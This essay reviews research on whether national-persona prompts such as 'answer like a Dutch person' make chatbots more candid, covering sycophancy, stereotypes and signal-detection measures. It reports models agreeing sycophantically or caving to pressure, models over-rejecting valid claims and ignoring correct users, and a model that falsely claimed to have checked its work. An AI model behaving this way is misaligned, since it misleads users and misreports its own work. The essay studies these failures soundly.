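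One change affected the email's meaning as well as its politeness. In the English request for a deadline extension, the employee explains that a colleague's data isn't up to date. The translation made with the list of norms added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". This is a normal way to show humility in Japanese, but it also makes the employee admit to a mistake that the original email doesn't mention. A prompt about politeness can therefore change what a message claims, which is a problem for anyone who only wants to change its tone.

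These emails followed norms that model developers and language experts describe as Japanese, and the indirectness, at least, has some basis in how Japanese people write. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write to a supervisor in their own language. They counted markers of indirectness and softening, such as apologies and polite request forms, per 100 words. Without AI, the Japanese participants used significantly more of these markers than the Americans did.

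Participants also wrote one email with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect draft. They could edit the drafts freely, but on average more than 85% of the words in their final emails came from the draft. The table shows how the number of markers per 100 words changed compared with the email they wrote alone:

| Participants | Size of change with direct draft | Size of change with indirect draft |
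|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 3.70 | 0.23 |
| American | 0.53 | 4.90 |

Sakai and colleagues emphasize that a mismatched draft pulls people away from their usual style, but their results also bear on whether models caricature Japanese indirectness. The researchers chose the most indirect drafts they could get from three popular models, yet these barely changed how many markers of indirectness Japanese participants used. By this count, the drafts were about as indirect as ordinary Japanese emails. But the count doesn't show whether the models used the markers in the right places, and the drafts didn't come from nationality prompts. A model told to write "like a Japanese person" might exaggerate more.

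### Do national reputations match national character?

National reputations are often wrong about personality, though Japanese email writers may fit theirs. *National character does not reflect mean personality trait levels in 49 cultures* (Terracciano et al., 2005) compared descriptions of national character from 3,989 people with personality scores of members of each culture, based on self-descriptions and descriptions by observers. The descriptions of national character were reliable, but they didn't match the scores.

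"Reliable" here means consistent, so people can largely agree about what a nation is like and still be wrong. A language model can pick up the same mistake, because if thousands of travel guides and jokes call the Dutch blunt, it will learn to associate them with bluntness whether or not they are blunt. The US National Institute on Aging, in an account published in Mongabay's *Simplified stereotypes of typical Americans, Brazilians, Chinese are common but mistaken* (2005), suggested that such beliefs probably come more from a country's economy, history, customs and myths than from observing its people.

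Psychologists have since challenged the personality scores themselves, because people may judge themselves against those around them. In a country where everyone is blunt, someone of average bluntness may report being no blunter than others. If people in a tactful country also compare themselves with their neighbors, the two countries will get similar scores despite a real difference. Ratings by observers don't fully solve this, because observers from the same country may use the same local standard.

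This objection makes national reputations harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that any particular one is accurate. Counting what people say or write avoids the problem, and for Japanese and American emails the count agreed with the reputation. Most studies of Dutch directness have used questionnaires, but a count of how often Dutch people contradict each other would be better evidence.

Models also have trouble judging which stereotypes people in a given country would recognize. Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural (In)Competence*, gave four models statements that people somewhere in the world recognize as stereotypes, and asked whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognize each one. For all three countries, the models said yes too often. With English prompts about the United States, GPT-5.2 correctly rejected only 13% of the statements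 that Americans don't recognize, and the best of the four models rejected about 21%.

The models often did better when the prompt was in a language other than English, but not necessarily the language of the country being judged. Dutch prompts, for example, improved all three open models' judgments about the United States. The researchers read some of the explanations and found that the English ones were often too generic, while the Dutch ones were more specific to the country. They also suspect that safety training, which is strongest in English, makes models quick to label any offensive statement a stereotype.

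Spliethöver and colleagues tested which stereotypes Dutch people know, not what models associate with the Dutch. But if a model attributes other countries' stereotypes to the Netherlands, its portrayal of a Dutch person may include traits that have little to do with Dutch people.

### Is a stereotype good enough as shorthand?

Someone who asks for Dutch directness may not care whether real Dutch people are direct. The Hacker News commenter openly asks for the stereotype. "Dutch" works here like "Shakespearean" in a request for a Shakespearean insult. It names a familiar style in one word, and that style can be useful even if Shakespeare himself was polite. A caricature might suit this user better than an accurate imitation, since most Dutch people probably soften their criticism more than the stereotype suggests.

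There is some evidence that such short cues work. Naming a participant's country moved GPT-3.5's answers in the right direction more often than chance, and native speakers rated the Japanese emails about as highly without the long list of norms as with it. But these results don't show that naming a country can make a model more direct, so it may not work as shorthand for directness. GPT-4.5 changed its forms of address and apologies much more than its directness, and in Won and Hu's experiment, Dutch and East Asian personas changed the style of the answers in almost the same way.

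A stronger objection is that naming a nationality can change a model's opinions as well as its style. The surveys asked about abortion, trust and respect for authority, and naming a country changed the answers. A user who wants blunt comments on an essay about abortion might also get the model's idea of Dutch opinions on the subject. This is more likely with "You are Dutch" than with a request to use Dutch conversational norms, which limits the instruction to speech. None of these experiments compared the two, so we don't know how much that wording helps. The invented admission of fault in the Japanese email shows that even instructions about manners can affect content.

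Using a nationality as shorthand can also demean people. Many Dutch people might enjoy their reputation for honesty, but the stereotype also portrays them as rude, and hardly any of Wiercińska's Dutch respondents called directness a good thing. The Dutch stereotype is still partly a compliment, unlike some stereotypes about other nationalities. For example, the stereotype dataset includes the statement that Mexicans are lazy, which Americans recognize as a stereotype. A prompt that used "Mexican" as shorthand for minimal effort would plainly be insulting, and it would rely on the same technique as the Dutch prompt.

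There is little evidence that nationality prompts cause harm. Sakai and colleagues warn that software that automatically adapts to a user's culture may stereotype people, but their experiment didn't measure this. A prompt that one person writes for their own chatbot probably does little damage. The risk is greater if a company builds a product with, for example, a blunt "Dutch" voice and a deferential "Japanese" one, because millions of people could then hear these stereotypes every day.

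## Does more disagreement mean better judgment?

If a Dutch prompt works as people hope, a chatbot will disagree with its users more often. Whether its judgment has improved depends on which claims it disputes.

### Hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them. A tester can apply it to corrections by measuring the hit rate, H, which is the share of false claims that the model corrects, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of true claims that it disputes.

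The theory assumes that each claim gives the model some amount of evidence that the claim is false. False claims give more of it on average, but some true claims sound less plausible than some false ones. The model objects whenever the evidence passes a threshold. If the threshold drops, the model catches more false claims but also disputes more true ones.

The standard formulas appear in a study of when models decide to act, by Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*:

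d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination, the ability to tell false claims from true ones. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence for false claims and for true claims. The second, c, measures response bias, or how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the model leans towards agreeing, and a negative c means it leans towards objecting.

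The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above it, so z(84%) is about 1. By symmetry, z(16%) is about −1.

Suppose a tester tries two prompts on the same model and gets these invented results:

| | False claims corrected | True claims disputed | d′ | c |
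|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Prompt A | 80% | 24% | 1.55 | −0.07 |
| Prompt B | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

Without a persona, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or 1.53. Both prompts raise the share of false claims corrected to 80%, so a test using only false claims would rate them equally. But prompt A leaves d′ almost unchanged. It mainly lowers the threshold for objecting, so the model objects more but is only about as good at spotting errors as before. Prompt B raises d′, which means the model gets better at telling false claims from true ones.

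Whether prompt A helps or hurts accuracy depends on how often users are wrong. If half of their claims are false, prompt A slightly raises the share the model handles correctly, from 75% to 78%. But most of what people tell a chatbot is probably true. If only 100 of 1,000 claims are false, the model without a persona handles 60 false claims and 810 true ones correctly, or 87% of the total. With prompt A, it handles 80 false claims and 684 true ones correctly, or about 76%. It catches 20 more errors but disputes 126 more true claims. Prompt B raises accuracy to 89%.

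Overall accuracy can also mislead, because a model that never objected would score 90% here. Someone who thinks a missed error is more than about six times as bad as a mistaken objection should still prefer prompt A to no persona. That weighting may be reasonable for advice about heart attacks, but it is hard to justify for trivia.

These measures also need many hard claims. With 100 true and 100 false claims, the margin of error on each d′ in the table is about ±0.4, so even prompt B's gain could be due to chance. The claims need to be hard because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so d′ can't be calculated for a model that gets everything right, as happened in Kelkar and colleagues' check on 16 factual claims.

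### Bias is easier to change than discrimination

Dong and colleagues found that two models can be about equally accurate but make opposite mistakes. They studied whether a model should take an action, not whether it should disagree, but users of Dutch prompts should worry about the same pattern. On one test of when to use a software tool, Gemma 2 9B was 65% accurate and Phi-3.5 Mini 64%, with equal weight given to cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't. Gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, and Phi used it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have. Telling a model to be bolder would therefore make sense for Gemma but not for Phi.

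The researchers then asked 44 open models questions such as whether a humidifier is a wise choice for a very dry room. Larger models in the same family were usually better at telling good actions from bad ones, but size didn't determine how readily they said yes. Of two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one leaned toward yes and the other toward no. Adding a direction to a model's internal activity changed how readily it said yes without significantly changing how well it told good actions from bad ones. When the researchers trained such a shift into models, accuracy rose in those that had been too cautious and fell in those that had been too permissive. A blunt persona could similarly help a chatbot that agrees too readily and make one that already disagrees too much worse.

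Part of a model's bias may be a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues also asked the questions in reverse, for example "Is using the tool a mistake?" In four of the 16 models they checked this way, the apparent caution was almost entirely a preference for answering "No". A Dutch persona might create the same preference, since the Dutch are known partly for their willingness to say no. To check, a tester could ask both "Is this claim true?" and "Is this claim false?" A model that has become better at spotting errors should switch its answer when the question is reversed.

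Simple information in a prompt can move the threshold too. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts came from an AI after a prompt told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts did. In all 14 comparisons where the models gave a reasonable mix of answers under both prompts, the higher figure made them say "AI" more readily, but their ability to tell AI texts from others changed reliably in only three. If a model takes "answer like a Dutch person" as a hint that objections are expected, it could similarly disagree more readily without getting much better at telling when disagreement is warranted.

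A model can lean towards objecting without any persona. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) asked models whether causal claims were valid. Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, rejected 96% of the invalid claims but also 60% of the valid ones. By the formulas above, its d′ is about 1.5, the same as for the invented model without a persona, but its c is −1.0, a strong lean towards objecting.

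One of the claims was that striking a match caused it to light. Haiku answered no, because oxygen, the chemicals in the match head and the absence of wind were also necessary. That is true, but it isn't a good reason to reject the claim. A persona known for bluntness could produce many more objections of this kind.

### What happens to valid claims when a model agrees less?

Nobody has run a two-sided test of a nationality prompt, but several groups have run such tests on other ways to reduce sycophancy. Most of these methods change the model itself, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of what a prompt will do.

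*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on both sides of 25 topics. For example, a user said in one conversation that cats are better than dogs, and in another that dogs are better than cats. A model that agrees with both is going along with the user. Testing only one side can be misleading. The model agreed 90% of the time when a user said books are better than movies, which looks sycophantic, but it mostly disagreed when a user said the reverse, so its answers apparently favor books.

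Buchan then pushed the model towards disagreement by adding a direction to its internal activity, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89%. But its agreement with facts, such as that the Earth is round or that the Moon landing was real, also fell by about 20%. The model had already rejected the false versions of these claims at least 94% of the time, so on factual topics the method had almost no room to improve its answers and mostly made them worse.

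The method reduced agreement with true claims much less than it reduced sycophancy. Among claims that the model had accepted about equally often at first, agreement fell by 89% for sycophantic ones and 14% for true ones. This result comes from one small model, and the method barely worked on another.

Changing the prompt worked better. The original prompt told the model to act as "a friend having a casual conversation". When Buchan removed that persona and just asked whether the model agreed, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5%, while the model still accepted all the true facts in that comparison. So changing a prompt can reduce sycophantic agreement selectively, at least when the change removes a persona that was causing the problem. The improvement came partly from the model declining to take sides, though. When asked about cats and dogs, it no longer endorsed either,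 which might disappoint a user looking for blunt opinions.

Training a model to disagree can make it ignore users who are right. For *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 cases in which a model had answered incorrectly. A user then suggested the correct answer and added "I am not sure". Models trained against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections.

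The next table compares that training with two alternatives. One is a prompt to think step by step. The other is SMART, the researchers' own method, which explores many lines of reasoning and rewards the steps that bring the model closer to the right answer:

| Model and method | Correct answers despite a user's false claim | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, step-by-step prompt | 9.3% | 60.9% |
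| Mistral 7B, trained to disagree with false claims | 23.8% | 27.4% |
| Mistral 7B, SMART | 42.6% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, step-by-step prompt | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained to disagree with false claims | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

Training the models to disagree made them better at resisting false claims but much worse at accepting true ones, as with prompt A in the invented example. SMART did better on both, as we would expect from a gain in discrimination. Beigi and colleagues don't report the untrained models' acceptance rate, so the closest baseline is the step-by-step prompt, which may also have affected the models' answers.

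Someone writing a prompt might prevent some of the damage by also asking the model to say when the user is right. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) took a similar precaution in training, using examples of users who were right as well as users who were wrong so that the models wouldn't learn to disagree with everyone.

But having both kinds of example doesn't always solve the problem. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often four small models gave up correct answers when a user simply pushed for a wrong one, and how often they fixed wrong answers after receiving a note with real evidence. Across four sets of questions, training the models to resist pressure made them yield less in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, it also made them less responsive to evidence, though in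 a few cases by only one to three points.

In the worst case, on a set of fact-checking questions, training made Llama 3.1 8B give in to pressure 33 points less often but also fix its mistakes 54 points less often. On questions about little-known people and works, the same kind of training reduced giving in by 42 points and increased the fixing of mistakes by 10. Training on both goals together helped, but it failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations.

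Ma and colleagues think the two behaviors depend on some of the same parts of the network. For one set of questions, they listed the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behavior, and 32 to 45 of them were on both lists. But the evidence in these tests always supported the right answer, so we can't tell whether the models could distinguish good evidence from bad.

A math test in Chang's experiments gave a more encouraging result. GPT-5.1 attempted 500 problems, once with a wrong hint from the user and once with a correct one. With several methods that had it recheck its own work, the model accepted every correct hint but also 8% to 11% of the wrong ones. With Chang's method, it accepted 88% of the correct hints and none of the wrong ones, and it solved 90.5% of the problems, compared with 84% to 86% with the other methods.

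Chang's method uses a separate model to judge the answering model's work. The judge doesn't have the correct answers, so it checks whether the final answer follows from the written reasoning and rejects answers that rest only on the user's hint. After a rejection, the answering model tries again with a new persona, "a highly skeptical, rigorous reasoner" who must ignore all hints.

The method rejected more of both correct and incorrect hints, so part of its success may come from objecting more readily. This did little harm in this setting because the model could usually still solve the problem itself after rejecting a correct hint. A user whose true claim the model disputes doesn't have the same protection. Chang also didn't test the skeptical persona separately from the judge, and warns that too skeptical a tone can make a model reject nearly everything.

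### When giving in is reasonable

These tests depend on being able to tell sycophancy from a sensible change of mind. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that the two are closely related. A user's statement is evidence, though often weak, and a good adviser takes evidence into account. On this view, a model is sycophantic about facts when it gives the user's word more weight than it deserves.

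Bayes' rule, which Shapira and colleagues treat as an ideal and not as a description of how models work, shows how much weight that might be. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The model is 80% sure of A, and the user says B:

new odds of A = old odds of A × (chance of the user saying B if A is right ÷ chance of the user saying B if B is right)

The model's old odds on A are 4 to 1. If users like this one are right 70% of the time, the new odds are 4 × (0.3 ÷ 0.7), or about 1.7 to 1. The model should be 63% sure of A, so it should keep its answer but sound less certain. If such users are right 90% of the time, its confidence in A should fall to 31%, and it should switch. But if it was 99% sure of A at the start, a user who is right 90% of the time should only lower its confidence to 92%.

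A persona that never backs down is a problem because the right response depends on the model's confidence in its answer and how much the user is likely to know. The prompt "answer like a Dutch person" gives no information about either.

Shapira and colleagues tested their view on four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They took questions the models could answer correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it was the user's own belief. They followed the source more often when its stated record of accuracy was higher. When a user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's answer.

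The models gave in about as often when the prompt said that only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would see it. If they were trying to please the user, they should have given in less when the user couldn't see the answer. This is good evidence that flattery isn't the whole explanation, though it doesn't rule flattery out. Both versions of the prompt said that only correctness would count, which ordinary users rarely say. A model could also have learned to defer because users rewarded it, and then kept deferring even when no user would see the answer. An unsupported claim still moved the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, which is hard to justify as a response to evidence.

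The most useful result for anyone choosing a model or a prompt is a comparison of two versions of Claude. For half of the questions in this test, the suggested answer was correct and the model's own first answer was wrong:

| Model | Adopts the user's suggestion | Adopts a trustworthy source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would look much better on a test that only counted how often models give in to users, but it was also far less willing to listen to an expert or a textbook. Prompting a model against sycophancy similarly made it less likely both to give in to users and to listen to experts or textbooks. In two open models, Shapira and colleagues deleted the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that most supported sycophantic answers. The models then gave in to users less, but also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable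 sources.

The field's vocabulary can hide this difference. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one after a user objects "regressive sycophancy", and a change from wrong to right "progressive sycophancy". In that study, even the support for the correct answers was made up, so a model could end up right for a bad reason. Still, most users would welcome a change from wrong to right, so a prompt that prevented both kinds of change would not clearly be an improvement.

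Models do seem to give in more easily when their original answer is wrong. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found this pattern, although the models also gave up many correct answers.

Even an empty challenge such as "Are you sure?" can help if it makes the model think again. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions and found that the effect depended on how long the reply could be. When Qwen3 4B could write only 96 tokens (roughly 70 words) before its final answer, a challenge made it fix 12% of its wrong answers and abandon 8% of its right ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it fixed 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

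Lee also gives a rule for when such a challenge helps. If r is the share of wrong answers that the model repairs and k is the share of right answers on which it caves, then a challenge raises accuracy only when the model's original accuracy is below this level:

break-even accuracy = r ÷ (r + k)

For Qwen3 4B with long replies, this is 43.2 ÷ (43.2 + 13.6), or 76%. The model started at 66%, so it had more to gain than to lose. A model that is usually right has fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers to lose, so it should change its answers less readily.

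The forum prompt for ChatGPT combines Dutch directness with extreme terseness, which Lee's result suggests could backfire. A one-line answer may be too short for the model to work out that the user is right. The risk is smaller for models that reason privately before they answer, as many newer ones do. Lee tested models of up to 8 billion parameters with private reasoning turned off.

### Scoring hedges against the facts

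A model can make the right objections and still express the wrong amount of confidence in them. When a model judges its own answers rather than telling true claims from false ones, discrimination means being more confident when right than when wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates this from calibration, as Yates and colleagues did in their quiz. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. For example, a model could be right 80% of the time and always claim to be 80% sure.

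A tester has to turn hedges into numbers before scoring them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), three language models rated how confident sentences sounded on a scale from 0 to 100, based only on their wording. The tester can then check whether each correction was right and calculate the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, as Yates and colleagues did for people.

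Suppose a model makes 100 corrections, of which 80 are right, and raters judge that "That's wrong" sounds 95% sure, "I'm fairly sure that's wrong" 80%, "I think that's wrong" 70%, and "That might be wrong" 50%. Here are three invented ways to word the same corrections:

| Style | Wording | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | "That's wrong" 40 times (38 right), "I think that's wrong" 40 times (32 right), "That might be wrong" 20 times (10 right) | 0.14 |
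| Uniform | "I'm fairly sure that's wrong" 100 times (80 right) | 0.16 |
| Blunt | "That's wrong" 100 times (80 right) | 0.18 |

The uniform style is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help users decide which corrections to check. The selective style scores best because it mostly hedges where the model is less reliable, although "I think" slightly understates how reliable those corrections are. The blunt style scores worst. If a Dutch prompt turned the selective style into the blunt one, the model would make no new mistakes and would sound more candid, but users would have less information about which corrections are reliable.

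Models often sound too sure already, and some evidence suggests hedges can help. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that adding "possibly" to statements brought some Gemma models' confidence closer to their accuracy, though such words had inconsistent effects overall.

Another way to score hedges avoids the need to put a number on each phrase. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) uses a statistic called Yule's Y, which measures how strongly two yes-or-no properties go together. Here the properties are whether a correction is plain or hedged and whether it is right or wrong:

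Y = (√(plain and right × hedged and wrong) − √(plain and wrong × hedged and right)) ÷ (the same two roots added together)

Y is 1 if every plain correction is right and every hedged one is wrong, and 0 if hedging is unrelated to accuracy. In the selective style, 38 of 40 plain corrections and 42 of 60 hedged ones are right, so its Y is about 0.48. Y is undefined for the other two styles because they never vary their wording.

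Raters should judge the phrases in the language that users will read, since Japanese readers, for instance, discount hedges that English readers take seriously. Testers should also compare wording only on claims that the model disputes both with and without the Dutch prompt. Otherwise, a persona that adds many easy objections could score better on hedging without hedging any differently.

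## Does the nationality add anything to a plain request for candor?

Someone who wants a chatbot to correct them can ask for that without mentioning a country. A Dutch prompt is worth using only if it works better than the plain request or does less damage. Nobody has compared the two directly, but researchers have tested several simpler options, including giving the model an honest character, telling it not to be sycophantic, and turning the user's claims into questions.

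### A character named Andrew

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models keep their position over five turns of conversation. In 100 debates, the model defended an assigned position while the user repeatedly disagreed without giving reasons. In 200 other conversations, the user asked a question based on a false assumption, then insisted on the assumption by offering anecdotes and questioning the model's credibility. The score is the average number of turns before the model first gave in, up to a maximum of 5.

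One prompt told the model that it was "an independent thinker who values honesty and critical reasoning". Another gave the same description to a character called Andrew and had the model answer as him. Comparing these two prompts comes close to testing a label, since the description stays the same, although the Andrew prompt also talks about the character in the third person. Averaged over 11 models, the scores were:

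| Prompt | Debates | False assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 3.91 | 2.43 |
| Independent thinker | 3.67 | 2.58 |
| Independent thinker named Andrew | 4.59 | 2.48 |
| Independent thinker, told not to be sycophantic | 3.68 | 2.55 |
| Andrew, told not to be sycophantic | 4.62 | 2.54 |

Naming the character Andrew made models hold their assigned position almost a full turn longer in debates. Much of the gain came from weaker models. Qwen 2.5 7B went from 1.1 turns to 4.0, while GPT-4o was already close to 5 and didn't improve. But the debate score measures how long a model defends its assigned position, so defending a bad position scores just as well.

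When the user assumed something false, neither the name nor the instruction against sycophancy made a clear difference, and no model's scores varied significantly across the four "independent thinker" prompts. So a persona can make a model much more stubborn without making it noticeably better at correcting errors, and a tester who only ran debates would miss this.

The debate figures for the instruction are hard to interpret because the paper prints the same wording for the "independent thinker" prompts with and without the instruction. The version for false assumptions is clearly different, since it tells the model to trust its own knowledge and ignore the user's opinions and corrections. That could also make the model ignore a user who is right.

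In another 200 conversations, in which the user's question assumed a stereotype, a more specific instruction helped GPT-4o more than a name did. It resisted for 1.5 turns as an independent thinker, 1.8 turns as Andrew, and 3.0 turns when the prompt left out Andrew but asked for a focus on ethical reasoning.

### Asking instead of telling

Users can also phrase their own messages differently. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared replies to questions such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" with replies to statements of the same claim. The researchers wrote 40 questions on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten statements. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all of them. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then scored every reply, including their own, from 0 to 15 for flattery,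 excessive agreement and similar behavior.

Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Replies to statements scored higher, especially when the user wrote "I believe", and slightly higher still with "I am convinced". So the researchers compared having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering with telling it to answer "without being sycophantic".

They report the results as coefficients on a log-odds scale, where lower means less sycophancy. The coefficient was 1.13 with no remedy and 0.51 with the instruction. The difference gives the change in the odds of a higher sycophancy score:

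e^(0.51 − 1.13) = 0.54

The instruction cut those odds by about 46%. The odds fell by 62% when the answering model first rephrased the statement as a question, and by 81% when a separate model did the rephrasing and the answering model received only the question.

The lower score doesn't mean that the models judged the claims better. A question gives the model less of an opinion to agree with, so the drop is partly expected. The typical score was only 1 out of 15, so there wasn't much sycophancy to remove. Dubois and colleagues note that rephrasing could encourage noncommittal answers where the user needs clear guidance. All 40 questions were debatable, and they didn't test whether answers to factual questions stay correct.

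Rephrasing may help with facts too. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that most models objected more often when someone asked directly whether a statement was true. Hong and colleagues also took false assumptions that models had failed to point out and asked the models to classify them as true or false. The models correctly called them false in 51% to 75% of cases. The lower figure is no better than chance, so some models may not have known the answer, and neither a direct question nor a Dutch persona can supply missing knowledge.

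### Telling a model not to go along

The most detailed test of a plain instruction used factual questions and included users who were right. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three Chinese models on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches, with and without reasoning before the answer. The user said which answer they believed. In some runs, the prompt also included an instruction not to agree with the user unless the claim was true. The models could only answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain".

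This table shows the percentage of each kind of answer before and after the researchers added the instruction:

| Model | User wrong: correct answers | User wrong: incorrect answers | User wrong: uncertain answers | User right: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51.7 → 54.4 | 26.8 → 26.0 | 21.5 → 19.6 | 57.0 → 55.9 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 56.1 → 63.3 | 41.4 → 33.5 | 2.5 → 3.2 | 71.0 → 64.4 |
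| DeepSeek | 47.4 → 47.3 | 22.1 → 15.8 | 30.5 → 36.9 | 48.1 → 44.8 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning | 54.8 → 51.6 | 26.9 → 22.8 | 18.3 → 25.6 | 63.9 → 57.2 |
| Doubao | 42.1 → 37.8 | 21.6 → 12.3 | 36.3 → 50.0 | 52.7 → 42.5 |
| Doubao, reasoning | 63.0 → 58.5 | 31.1 → 31.5 | 5.9 → 10.0 | 73.1 → 69.5 |

When the user was wrong, the instruction usually reduced incorrect answers. But it also made DeepSeek and Doubao answer "Uncertain" more often, and they gave no more correct answers than before. For someone with a false belief, an uncertain answer is still better than agreement. But a test that only counted agreement would record an uncertain answer as a success even when the model had answered correctly without the instruction.

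The instruction made Qwen with reasoning judge more independently of the user, but not more accurately overall. Without the instruction, Qwen was 15 points more accurate when the user was right than when the user was wrong. With it, the gap was 1 point. If half of users are right, Qwen answers about 64% of questions correctly with or without the instruction, because it stops copying users' mistakes but also stops benefiting from their knowledge. By the same calculation, DeepSeek and Doubao lose about 2 to 7 points of accuracy.

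The instruction may not have caused all of the added uncertainty. The prompt containing it also explained when to answer "Uncertain", for example when the model isn't sure enough, and the other prompts didn't. A cleaner test would have included those rules in every prompt. The answer key is also imperfect evidence of the truth, since it was drawn from web passages with a language model's help.

Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open models eight versions of the same messages. Most versions added a line about the user's confidence, distress or wish for reassurance, but one asked for an independent judgment. A smaller check of how much the exact wording matters compared this request with two paraphrases of it. The original request reduced agreement with statements based on unsupported assumptions by 19.6 percentage points, and the paraphrases reduced it by an average of 18.2 points.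 On personal conflicts in which forum readers had blamed the user, the original reduced support for the user by 4.2 points and the paraphrases by 2.9.

The effect of asking for independence therefore doesn't seem to depend on one particular wording, though averaging two paraphrases could hide a difference between them. Other things the user writes can matter just as much. Asking for reassurance raised agreement by 22.4 points on the statements and 15.3 points on the conflicts, so someone who sets up a blunt persona and then writes "please tell me I'm right" may undo most of the persona's effect.

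Huang and colleagues also measured how often two versions of the same message led to different verdicts. For Llama 3.2 3B, an average of 23% of pairs disagreed on the statements. For comparison, if one version out of eight changes the verdict, 7 of the 28 pairs disagree, or 25%. So if a Dutch prompt beats a plain request by a point or two, and each was tested in only one wording, the wording could explain the difference. Every statement was questionable and every user in the conflicts was supposedly at fault, so *SyPS* can't show whether asking for independence also made models reject good claims.

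### Is it only a performance of candor?

Some forum users think prompts like these only make a model act candid. One of them tried a long prompt that told OpenAI's o3 model to triple-check everything and look for flaws in its own reasoning. On math tasks, the answers didn't improve, but the model falsely claimed to have checked more thoroughly. By the same logic, a Dutch persona would add the signs of frankness, such as criticism and a dry tone, without the work that makes criticism useful.

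The Andrew experiment fits this objection well. Playing a strong-minded character made models much better at sticking to an assigned opinion, which is a kind of acting, but no better at correcting false assumptions.

"Performance" does not describe Liu and colleagues' results well. Their models answered with a single word, which left no room for a critical tone, yet the instruction still changed many answers. The models became less likely to follow the user, whether the user was correct or mistaken.

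The best evidence against the objection is Buchan's finding that changing the prompt nearly eliminated the model's tendency to agree with both sides of an argument, while the model still accepted true facts. But that change removed a persona, a friend having a casual conversation, so it is weak support for adding a Dutch one.

The forum user's alternative, asking the model to check a particular idea, has more support. Turning a statement into a question does much the same thing, and in Dubois and colleagues' experiment it worked better than a general instruction. Another participant predicted that a model would improve if it played someone known for being right. This is easy to test, but it doesn't favor a Dutch persona, because the Dutch are known for frankness rather than accuracy.

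### What developers let a persona change

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules both treat honesty as more than a matter of tone. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version of the Model Spec, lists "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" as default rules that users can change, and expressing uncertainty as a guideline, the weakest kind of rule. A Dutch persona might therefore be more likely to remove a model's hedges than to change which claims the model treats as true.

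OpenAI has also measured its models' overall compliance with the Model Spec, reporting 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover all kinds of behavior, so they don't show how often a persona changes a model's factual claims.

Anthropic wants its model Claude to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest" (*Claude's Constitution*, 2026) and, according to the announcement, to hold "high standards of honesty". Role-play complicates this. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi explains that Anthropic uses the term "performative assertions" for what Claude says as a devil's advocate or another character. These aren't lies in the ordinary sense, because both sides know Claude is playing a part.

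One reason to prefer a request about style, such as "Tell me plainly when I'm wrong", is that it doesn't give the model a character to play. If a user writes "You are a Dutch person", it may be unclear whether a blunt objection is the model's own assessment or a line that suits the character.

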